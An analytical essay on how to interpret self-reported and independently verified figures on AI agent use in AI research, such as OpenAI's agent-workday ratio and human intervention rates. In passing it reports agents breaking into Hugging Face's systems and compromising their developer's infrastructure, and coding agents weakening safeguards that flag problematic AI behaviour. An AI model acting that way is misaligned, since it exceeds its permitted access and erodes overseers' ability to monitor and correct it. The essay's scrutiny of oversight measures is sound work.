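# Self-reported and independently verified measures of AI agent performance, and how to weigh them

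## The two figures and the people who measure them

In *Research acceleration*, a post published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by an AI agent. OpenAI also reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours.

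An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little or no instruction between steps. Suppose a programmer at an AI company wants to know why a training run (the long computation in which a new model learns from data) keeps crashing. She describes the fault to an agent, which reads the logs, edits some code, starts a short test, reads the resulting error and tries something else. It may launch further agents to look into side questions. Meanwhile she does other work and may well be running other agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that at peak times in the autumn of 2026, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running four or more at once. If she checks on the agent and finds it working on the wrong fault, she can correct it, redirect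 it or take over the job herself, and any of these is an intervention. When the agent produces a result, she accepts or drops it.

Work accepted from an agent may still need correcting. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to fix.

### Activity, capability and outcome

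Each stage of such a session has something to count, but the counts measure different things. Activity is how much the agent does, measured in hours run, lines written or money spent on computing. Capability is what a model can do in a test, under conditions the tester has fixed. Outcome is the useful work delivered, which in the example would be a training run that no longer crashes.

Suppose the programmer assigns one agent to the fault on Monday and accepts its repair after it runs for eight hours. On Tuesday she assigns three agents to a similar fault for eight hours each and keeps only the best repair. Activity has tripled, from one agent-workday to three, but the outcome is still one repair, and capability is unchanged because she used the same model. Activity can also fall while capability rises. If a better model arrives on Wednesday and makes the same kind of repair in two hours,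 activity falls to a quarter of Monday's level and the outcome is the same.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures agent activity, which is easy to mistake for results. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the figure equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, and many of those hours run in parallel. In Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) wrote that the agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for every day the human researchers worked. Nothing in OpenAI's post supports the word "output". The article also treated the four to eight hours in the second figure as the time the agents had taken, but that figure estimates how long a person would have needed.

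OpenAI itself is more careful with the numbers than that. Its September post warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with these metrics, because research has many bottlenecks and the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of people's time. In a November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company sorted its measurements into research inputs, process and outputs, and it counted coding agents as inputs, alongside data, human labour and computing power. That seems right, because a company that hires more people still has to check separately whether it gets more results. An earlier OpenAI post, *How agents are transforming work*, reported that median use of the company's coding agent in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, an increase that is compatible with almost any change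 in research output.

Capability tests have different weaknesses. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, looked at the available benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) for AI research and found only a few of high quality. Most of these had no human score for comparison, or only a score for people given eight or forty hours. METR also thought an agent could plausibly do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear how far better scores raise productivity once the model has to fit into a real workplace.

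The remaining measure, outcome, is the one most readers want to know about and the hardest to get. The ideal experiment would compare the same researchers' productivity with and without AI help, but METR considers this very difficult to do accurately. OpenAI says of its own metrics that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that the rate at which agents succeed at real tasks would be more useful but is complex to develop and validate. The company's second headline figure is of this more useful kind. It is based on successful tasks, so it is closer to outcomes than the 3.1, but it measures the human help that went into those tasks, not how much they were worth.

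### What "independent" can mean

Both of OpenAI's figures are self-reported, meaning that the model's developer measured and published them itself. A measurement is independently verified if an outsider made it or recomputed it from the developer's underlying records. Repeating a self-reported figure does not verify it, so the 3.1 was still self-reported when Fortune printed it two days after OpenAI posted it.

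Whoever does the measuring, showing change over time requires repeated measurements of one quantity by the same method. In its November update, OpenAI reported agent use of 5.7 agent-workdays. This figure isn't comparable with the 3.1 from August, so the two don't show that use nearly doubled. The 5.7, as Infobae reports, is per researcher per calendar day, whereas the 3.1 is per workday of human labour. The November figure can be compared with the May value in the same series, which it exceeded by a factor of 11. Even when the method stays the same, what is being measured can change. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise in its agents' success rates might come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over.

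"Independent" can refer to who chose the measure, who held the data, who did the analysis, or who could block publication, and an outsider may control one of these and have no say in the rest. OpenAI controlled all four for its own two figures. In other cases control was divided, and the most instructive of these is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR spent about 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed was due to AI. It estimated that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

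For that estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic also supplied the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that it saw scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but that Anthropic withheld a small number of items it judged too sensitive. METR did the analysis and drew the conclusions, although two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time gathering data, doing their own analysis and commenting. Anthropic could redact anything it liked before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right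 to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR's estimate counts as independently verified because an outsider worked it out from internal records. Even if McCandlish is right, though, nobody else can repeat the calculation.

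METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but the companies give it access and free use of their models, which it needs for its research.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed its own agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way, and if OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*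 (2026) objects to an earlier stage of the process, because in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessing team and picks the staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.) The objection seems fair, since even reviewers who are free to publish everything they learn can learn less if they can't speak to the right people. The four assessments cover the behaviour of models and the safeguards around them, and their announced subjects do not include the agent-workday ratio or the intervention rate.

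Outsiders can also have less control over an analysis than it seems. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated and had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

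### Why the figures matter

It matters who checks these figures because they bear on how far AI is taking over the work of building better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons for concern: people may understand and control less of the research as machines do more of it, and faster progress would leave everyone else less time to react. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely the extreme scenarios are, though most thought them possible enough to prepare for.

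Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and the argument relied to a considerable extent on self-reports from a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence either way because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

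Public forecasts draw on the same numbers. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. An error in the company's data would carry over into the forecast.

OpenAI says that the law should require it and other developers to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. Chan and colleagues say governments would want such data when deciding, for example, what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. They suggest giving some of the more sensitive measures only to auditors or officials. When the Georgetown workshop's report came out in January 2026, existing transparency laws did not focus on indicators of this kind, and outsiders depended almost entirely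 on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Outsiders cannot see much of the activity, because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

### Reasons to report high and reasons to report low

A developer that publishes such figures has conflicting interests in how they turn out. A high figure for agent use is good advertising for a company that sells agents. Two days after OpenAI's research post, its finance chief reused the 3.1 figure in an essay about revenue, customers and the company's prospects. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) presents it as an example of what customers, too, might now be able to do. A company whose research is speeding up can also make a better case to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same month that METR's report appeared.

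Developers also have reasons to report low figures. A developer that finds little acceleration stays further below the thresholds in its own safety policy and gives legislators less cause to intervene. In one known case, METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and concluded, as KSL reports, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's finding does not by itself establish a motive, because an understatement can come from caution, secrecy about methods, or data that was out of date by the time of publication.

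OpenAI's two headline figures appeal to different audiences. The 3.1 suggests that its agents do a great deal. The intervention figure suggests that people are still firmly involved, which is reassuring to anyone worried about control but less exciting to a buyer. Both figures may well be accurate. But a reader who wants to correct for the developer's interests cannot simply lower every self-reported number, because the developer would have been tempted to understate some of them.

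## How agent-workdays per human workday are counted

Whether 3.1 is too high or too low depends first on what OpenAI counted. The formula takes the running hours of all agents and the workdays of all staff over the same period:

agent-workday ratio = (agent hours ÷ 8) ÷ human workdays

OpenAI published the ratio but neither of the numbers used to calculate it. In its September post, OpenAI says the ratio covers its whole research organisation in mid-August 2026 and assumes an eight-hour workday. It adds that before June the agents' total running time was still below total human labour, so the ratio was under 1. It does not say whether "mid-August" means a day, a week or a longer average, or how it determined its people's working hours.

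In an appendix to the post, OpenAI says it calls everyone in the research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or give other support. It also says its metrics cover most but not all agent use, because the tools its staff rely on change so quickly. Any missing usage would make the published ratio too low, but OpenAI does not estimate how much is missing.

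An average of less than one running agent per person is enough to reach a ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. An agent that runs continuously for a week accumulates 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour agent-workdays, while a person with an ordinary job works five days, so the ratio is 4.2. If everyone in an organisation kept one agent running about three quarters of the time, including nights and weekends, the ratio would be 3.1.

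### Spending and experiments

Use at OpenAI is much more uneven than that. The company reported that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a finished model). At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000, nearly twelve times as much. Because the 3.1 is a total for the organisation, a few heavy users can account for most of it. If nine people in a group of ten run one agent-workday each and the tenth runs 22, the group's ratio is 3.1, which is far from any member's own figure.

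Spending has kept rising. The median researcher spent $1,500 a day in September, according to TechRadar, and $2,400 in October, according to OpenAI. At the 90th percentile, the figure rose from $11,000 to $23,000. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, bases its growth rate on trend lines fitted to OpenAI's spending data. Because the data come from OpenAI, this outside analysis cannot reveal an error in the company's records.

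The dollar amounts also value the work at the list prices of OpenAI's API, the service through which outside customers use its models, rather than at what OpenAI paid. Mink notes in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that the company has not disclosed its internal cost. With list prices, a switch to a more expensive model raises spending even if the agents run for the same number of hours. This may have happened in the summer. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which median daily spending is close to zero in February, reaches about $150 by June, stays there into July and then climbs to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just been given the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

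On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with heavy restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning, an important kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The typical researcher's agent use was surging during those weeks. Some of the extra agent time may have gone into the rebuilding, though OpenAI does not break it down that way. The episode shows how loosely agent activity and research progress can be connected.

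Large growth multiples need similar care. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December. Even moderate use produces a multiple that large when the starting level is almost zero.

OpenAI's other companion figure is the number of experiments per active experimenter, which in August was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise correlates with adoption of Codex, its coding agent, and also that its available computing power had grown significantly. More computing power can increase the number of experiments even without agents, and OpenAI has published nothing that separates the two causes. The divisor here is only the people who run experiments, whereas the divisor for the 3.1 figure is the labour of everyone in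 the organisation.

### Choices that move the ratio

A subagent is an agent started by another agent. Suppose an agent works for half an hour, starts three subagents that run for an hour and a half each, and stays open until they finish. The job takes two hours. Counting only the agent that a person launched gives two agent-hours, and counting all four gives 6.5. Excluding the time the first agent spends waiting reduces the four-agent total to five.

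Reports differ on whether OpenAI's ratio includes subagents. eWeek, citing MLQ, reports that it does. In Free Press Journal's account, subagents count only toward the number of agents a researcher has running at once, and OpenAI's wording supports this reading. Its sentence about subagents introduces a chart of how many researchers run four or more agents simultaneously, and it refers to "daily peaks", which fits a count of simultaneous agents but not a sum of hours. But just before giving the ratio, OpenAI uses the phrase "total agent runtime", which would naturally include subagents, so eWeek may be right. OpenAI has not said whether the ratio includes them.

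Parallel sessions are simpler because the formula adds them together by design. If a researcher runs four agents for two hours, that is one agent-workday. But nobody can calculate hours from OpenAI's figures on parallel use. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than 10% of the company's researchers were running at least 16 agents at once by mid-October. A peak of 16 agents could mean less than three agent-hours if they all ran for ten minutes, or 128 if they ran for a full working day.

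A single large job could also dominate the ratio. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* recounts OpenAI's announcement in September that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Suppose they ran without a break for three days in a research organisation of 1,000 people (an invented number). In a month of 21 working days, they would add 90,000 agent-workdays against 21,000 human workdays, raising that month's ratio by 4.3 without any change in how the other researchers worked. OpenAI has not said whether its metrics, which concern coding agents, would count such a job.

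How waiting time is counted may matter even more. A training run can last for days, and an agent monitoring one may need to work for only a minute each hour. Twenty-four hours of monitoring comes to three agent-workdays if the clock runs whenever the session is open, but only 24 minutes if it runs only while the agent is doing something. OpenAI lists monitoring runs among the uses that grew notably between January and August, so the choice could have a large effect.

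In its earlier post on agents at work, OpenAI reported that by June its heaviest users, those at the 99th percentile, regularly generated more than 60 hours of "agent turns" a day, which may indicate how it measures agent time. A turn is presumably the time between a person's request and the agent's reply. If so, the total includes time an agent spends waiting for a job in the middle of a request, but excludes time when nobody has asked for anything. OpenAI has not said whether it measured time the same way for the 3.1 figure.

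The ratio also includes work that comes to nothing. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that retries, dead ends and abandoned approaches all add running time. Counting them isn't unfair in itself, since human workdays also include plenty of wasted effort. But few managers would assign three people to the same repair and keep only the best result, as the programmer in the earlier example did with her agents.

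The number of human workdays also depends on how OpenAI defines a researcher and a workday. Its broad definition of a researcher includes support staff, whose workdays make the divisor larger. If OpenAI assumes everyone works eight hours a day but its staff work ten, it has undercounted human labour and the published ratio is too high.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in an organisation each work eight hours in one day, and their agents run for a total of 2,480 hours. At eight hours per workday, that makes 310 agent-workdays and 100 human workdays, so the ratio is 3.1. The table shows how this ratio changes under different counting rules, with the agents' logs unchanged.

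| Counting rule | Agent-workdays | Human workdays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agent hours, all staff, eight-hour human day | 310 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 40% of agent hours left out as waiting | 186 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Only 60 of the 100 staff counted as researchers | 310 | 60 | 5.2 |
| Staff really work ten hours a day | 310 | 125 | 2.5 |
| Waiting left out and ten-hour human day | 186 | 125 | 1.5 |

The 40%, the 60 staff and the ten hours are invented, because OpenAI has published none of the real values. The 5.2 is also slightly unfair, because it leaves 40 people out of the staff count but includes their agents' hours. If those 40 ran 480 of the 2,480 agent hours, leaving those hours out too lowers the ratio to 4.2. If all 100 people used agents equally, leaving out the 40 and their agents would give the same ratio as counting everyone.

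The rise from below 1 to 3.1 is more reliable than the 3.1 itself. If waiting always takes up 40% of agent time, excluding it lowers every value by 40% and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The trend is distorted only if the mix of work changes. Suppose the ratio was 0.9 in May, when waiting took up 20% of agent time, and 3.1 in August, when it took up 40%. The published ratio would have grown 3.4-fold, but the ratio without waiting would have grown only 2.6-fold. Some distortion is likely because OpenAI reports that its staff now give agents different work than they did in January, but it would have to be enormous to cancel the increase.

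### Running time and human work

Even with perfect records and agreed rules, the ratio would not show how many people's work the agents are doing. An agent can finish a person's full day of work in twenty minutes, or run all night and produce nothing usable. If an agent did as much in eight hours, on average, as a person does in two, 3.1 agent-workdays would equal about 0.8 of a human workday. If it did as much as a person does in forty hours, 3.1 agent-workdays would equal 15.5 human workdays. OpenAI has not published a conversion rate, and any single rate would average over very different tasks.

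The ratio would also change whenever the agents got faster. If they did the same work in half the time, it would drop from 3.1 to about 1.6.

The nearest outside estimate in human hours comes from Epoch AI, which studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex. It used language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced programmer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. The method has the advantage of excluding discarded work and waiting. However, Epoch AI warns that the language models' estimates are imperfect and give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the programmers would have built less or built it differently. The study also covers only one program, so it can't supply the missing rate for converting agent-workdays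 into human hours at OpenAI's research organisation.

In a July 2026 note on how to measure AI's part in AI research, METR wrote that the size of AI contributions is hard to assess relative to human effort, and that reports of those contributions are biased towards successes.

Some of the agents' hours at OpenAI replace human work. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers who had problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help have also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is closer to a measure of outcomes than the agents' running time is, because it concerns help that researchers no longer need from colleagues.

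The ratio also concerns one kind of work, as high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents produced. People still had to step in on many of the longer tasks, and that time presumably counts in the ratio as ordinary human labour, even though using the agents required it. This is consistent with OpenAI's warning that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its metrics. The company says progress is limited by tasks that are hard to automate and by computing power, which may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

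### Later figures and other companies

OpenAI has not published a later value in the same form as the 3.1. The November series uses calendar days, but the values iXBT gives, 0.5 at the start and 5.7 at the end, can be roughly converted. If researchers work five days in seven, multiplying by 7/5 gives about 0.7 agent-workdays per human workday in May and 8.0 in the autumn. The May result agrees with OpenAI's statement that the ratio was below 1 before June, which is some reason to think the two series count similar things. If they do, the ratio more than doubled within a few months of mid-August. This estimate is fragile because holidays, weekend work or a change in which tools OpenAI covers would shift it.

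No other developer appears to have published an agent-workday ratio, and no outsider appears to have recomputed OpenAI's. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Google published a chart of how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, much like one of OpenAI's, and Anthropic has not released data of comparable detail. Nothing Naam describes, including Google's chart, would allow a reader to divide agent hours by human hours.

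*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an academic study. It analyses Codex use inside and outside OpenAI and finds that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Its authors include professors at three business schools, but the study is OpenAI's own: the lead author works there, two of the professors were its paid contractors, and OpenAI's finance chief was one of the reviewers. The main measures are users, simultaneous agents and the amount of text produced, none of which is compared with human working time.

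Another company could quickly calculate its own ratio from its logs and payroll. To compare the result with OpenAI's 3.1, it would need to know how OpenAI counts subagents and waiting time.

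## How a human intervention rate is counted

Running time can be read directly from a log, but deciding whether a programmer's message to an agent was a correction takes judgement. For its September post, OpenAI left that judgement to what it calls an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that labels the sessions of other agents. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured by the estimated time a person would need. Its figure of "over half" is for tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group and covers successes from the previous six months.

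The post doesn't define an intervention. In one session, the programmer with the crashing training run might approve a command, answer a question about which logs to read, tell the agent it is working on the wrong fault, and ask for a chart after the repair. Only the third message is clearly a correction. The others are ordinary parts of working with an agent, but a broad definition could count them as interventions too. The post also doesn't give an exact percentage, the number of tasks, or any test of the classifier's accuracy.

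OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This makes sense for a success rate, but it may raise the intervention rate, because the comments programmers leave when they correct an agent make it easier to tell whether the work succeeded than when they silently accept the result. Suppose programmers intervened in 40 of 100 successful tasks. If the classifier can determine the outcome of 36 of those 40 but only 30 of the other 60, the published rate is 36 out of 66, or 55%, instead of the true 40%. Whether anything like this happened depends on what OpenAI accepted as proof of success, which it describes only as "ground truth".

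The time estimates are also uncertain. Naam notes that on tasks in a well-known benchmark, an expert in a particular field may need as little as a tenth of the time a generally skilled programmer would. A task that takes the programmer six hours could then take the expert 36 minutes, and OpenAI doesn't say which kind of person its estimates assume. Interventions could also inflate the estimates. If the classifier's input shows that someone had to step in five times, it may rate the task as hard and put it in a longer band, which would make long tasks seem to need more help than they do.

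In its chart of success rates over time, OpenAI dropped any point with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. The user minimum keeps one heavy user from dominating the rate. Fifty sessions is still a small sample, though. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate will fall between about 36% and 64% by chance 19 times out of 20. OpenAI mentions no such minimum for the chart that includes interventions.

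### Success with and without help

Because the intervention figure covers only successful tasks, it doesn't measure how many failed. For example, if "over half" means 55% and agents succeed at 40 out of every 100 tasks, they had help with 22 of those and no help with 18. If they succeed at 90, they had help with about 50 and no help with about 40. The second group is far better, with 10 failures instead of 60, but its intervention rate is the same.

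Some commentators took the figure for a failure rate. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, wrote about engineers untangling a "50% scrap rate" from robots that had run all night. Scrap is work that gets thrown away, but OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded. Free Press Journal made a smaller mistake by leaving out the word "successful", which made the rate seem to apply to all tasks of four to eight hours. The rate for all tasks could be very different. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 22 of them with human help, the overall rate could be anywhere from 22%, if people intervened in none of the failed tasks, to 82%, if they intervened in all of them.

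For most purposes the more useful number is the share of all tasks that agents complete alone:

unaided success rate = success rate × (1 − intervention rate among successes)

OpenAI published estimates of this rate in November. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the new figures are not a continuation of September's.

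The formula still allows a rough check of one against the other. If over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October needed help, the 35% that agents completed alone were less than half of all successes, so the total success rate must have been above 70%, which is high but possible. In March, when agents completed 13% alone, the total only had to be above 26%. Reading the remaining 65% in October as failures would also be a mistake, since it includes tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in.

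These averages cover very different kinds of work, so the mix of tasks can change them a lot. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and for serving models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. At OpenAI's rates, a team that split its tasks evenly between monitoring training runs and writing inference and serving code would have an unaided success rate of 52%, while a team with four monitoring tasks for every coding task would have a rate of 68%.

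Anthropic has published a similar-sounding number. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task can apparently count even if someone corrected Claude along the way. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the number. Anthropic also weights tasks by the human working time they represent, while OpenAI's rates appear to count every task in a band once. If an agent completes ten one-hour tasks and fails at a single ten-hour task, it has completed 91% of the tasks but 50% of the work measured in hours.

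### Longer tasks

OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Part of this is arithmetic, because a longer task has more moments at which something can go wrong. In the simplest model, interventions happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, in a task that is T hours long. The chance of at least one is then:

P = 1 − exp(−rT)

If half of all six-hour tasks have an intervention, this formula gives 11% for one-hour tasks. The same result follows without the exponential. The 50% chance of getting through six hours without an intervention is the product of six equal hourly chances. Each must be about 89%, because 0.89 to the sixth power is about 0.5. That leaves an 11% chance of an intervention in any one hour.

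With the same r, the chance is 37% for a four-hour task and 60% for an eight-hour task. So even within OpenAI's band, the rate depends heavily on whether most tasks are closer to four hours or eight.

A rate that combines tasks of different lengths can rise while the agents improve. A team might give its agents 80% one-hour tasks and 20% six-hour tasks. At the chances of intervention just given, its overall rate is 19%. The team then switches to a new model that needs help half as often per hour, becomes more ambitious, and reverses the mix to 80% six-hour tasks. People now intervene in only 6% of the one-hour tasks and 29% of the six-hour tasks, but the overall rate rises to 25%. With the old mix, it would have fallen to 10%.

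OpenAI avoids the worst of this problem by reporting the bands separately. But the tasks within a band can change in ways other than length. Researchers who learn which six-hour jobs their agents handle well will have to step in less often, even with the same model.

The constant rate is only an approximation. If most interventions clarify a vague request, they come at the start, and a six-hour task needs hardly more of them than a one-hour task. If an agent's early mistakes cause later ones, people will have to step in more often towards the end. T is also measured in human hours, but people intervene during the agent's running time, which may be much shorter.

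### Errors in the labels

Any classifier will mislabel some sessions. Its sensitivity is the share of sessions with an intervention that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of sessions without an intervention that it labels correctly. The rate it reports is made up of the real interventions it catches and its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

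Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires two values, and OpenAI's post gives neither. The table uses invented values to show what an observed intervention rate of 55% would mean.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if the classifier reports 55% |
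|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 56% |

Specificity will be low if the classifier mislabels ordinary follow-up questions as corrections, and sensitivity will be low if it misses people who take over without saying so. For example, a programmer who fixes the code in her own editor may leave no trace in the session. In the last row of the table, the classifier makes many errors of both kinds, but they happen to cancel out.

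"Over half" could therefore be wrong even as a rough estimate. If OpenAI's classifier has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, people intervened in well under half of the successful tasks.

Trends in the observed intervention rate are more reliable than its level, as long as the classifier stays the same. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, a fall of 10 points in the observed rate means a fall of about 15 points in the true rate, so the observed trend has the right direction but understates the change. A new classifier can change the observed rate even when the true rate is constant. If the true rate stays at 38%, switching to a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95 lowers the observed rate from 55% to 32%. This is one reason not to join OpenAI's September and November figures into a single series. OpenAI could estimate its classifier's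 false positive and false negative rates by having people check a random sample of sessions.

### Better agents or less attentive people

Even a perfectly labelled intervention rate can fall either because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because people notice fewer of them. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 30 out of every 100 tasks. A programmer who watches it closely catches 27 of these mistakes, so she intervenes in 27% of tasks. When she runs eight agents at once, she catches only 15, and her intervention rate drops to 15%. The agent is no more reliable, but 15 mistakes now get past her instead of 3.

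Counting only successes makes this harder to see. A mistake that nobody notices may ruin the task, which then drops out of the figure, or the classifier may miss the mistake too and count the task as a success without help. In October, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If a session like that otherwise went well and nobody noticed the change, it would make the intervention rate look better.

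Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other agents that customers build on its models. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 past sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

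Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, since those who found the tool unhelpful presumably stopped using it. Experienced users also intervene more than beginners only if interruptions alone are counted, and they probably intervene less if approving an action counts as an intervention.

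Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. This makes it less likely that staff intervened less because they had stopped paying attention, since inattention should have led to worse results. However, Claude produced the study's classifications, which weakens the evidence. Anthropic checked them against internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept it from reading customers' sessions.

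Anthropic counted interventions per session, while OpenAI counted tasks with at least one intervention. A drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session is nearly 40%, but it might barely change a figure like OpenAI's. If interventions were spread over sessions at random, the share of sessions with at least one would fall only from over 99% to 96%.

Many interventions also have little to do with mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% came from people who had received enough help to continue alone, another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from people who had changed their minds about what they wanted.

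Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. If OpenAI's classifier counts the answer to such a question as an intervention, an agent that asks before doing something doubtful will score worse than one that guesses, though many people would rather work with the agent that asks.

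Human involvement can appear to fall as tasks get harder. For agents built by Anthropic's customers, the study looked at single actions, such as running a piece of code. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in highly complex ones. OpenAI counted whole tasks instead and found that involvement rose with difficulty. Both can be true, because a job with hundreds of steps is very likely to need human help at some point, even though few people want to approve every step.

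### Driverless cars and customer service

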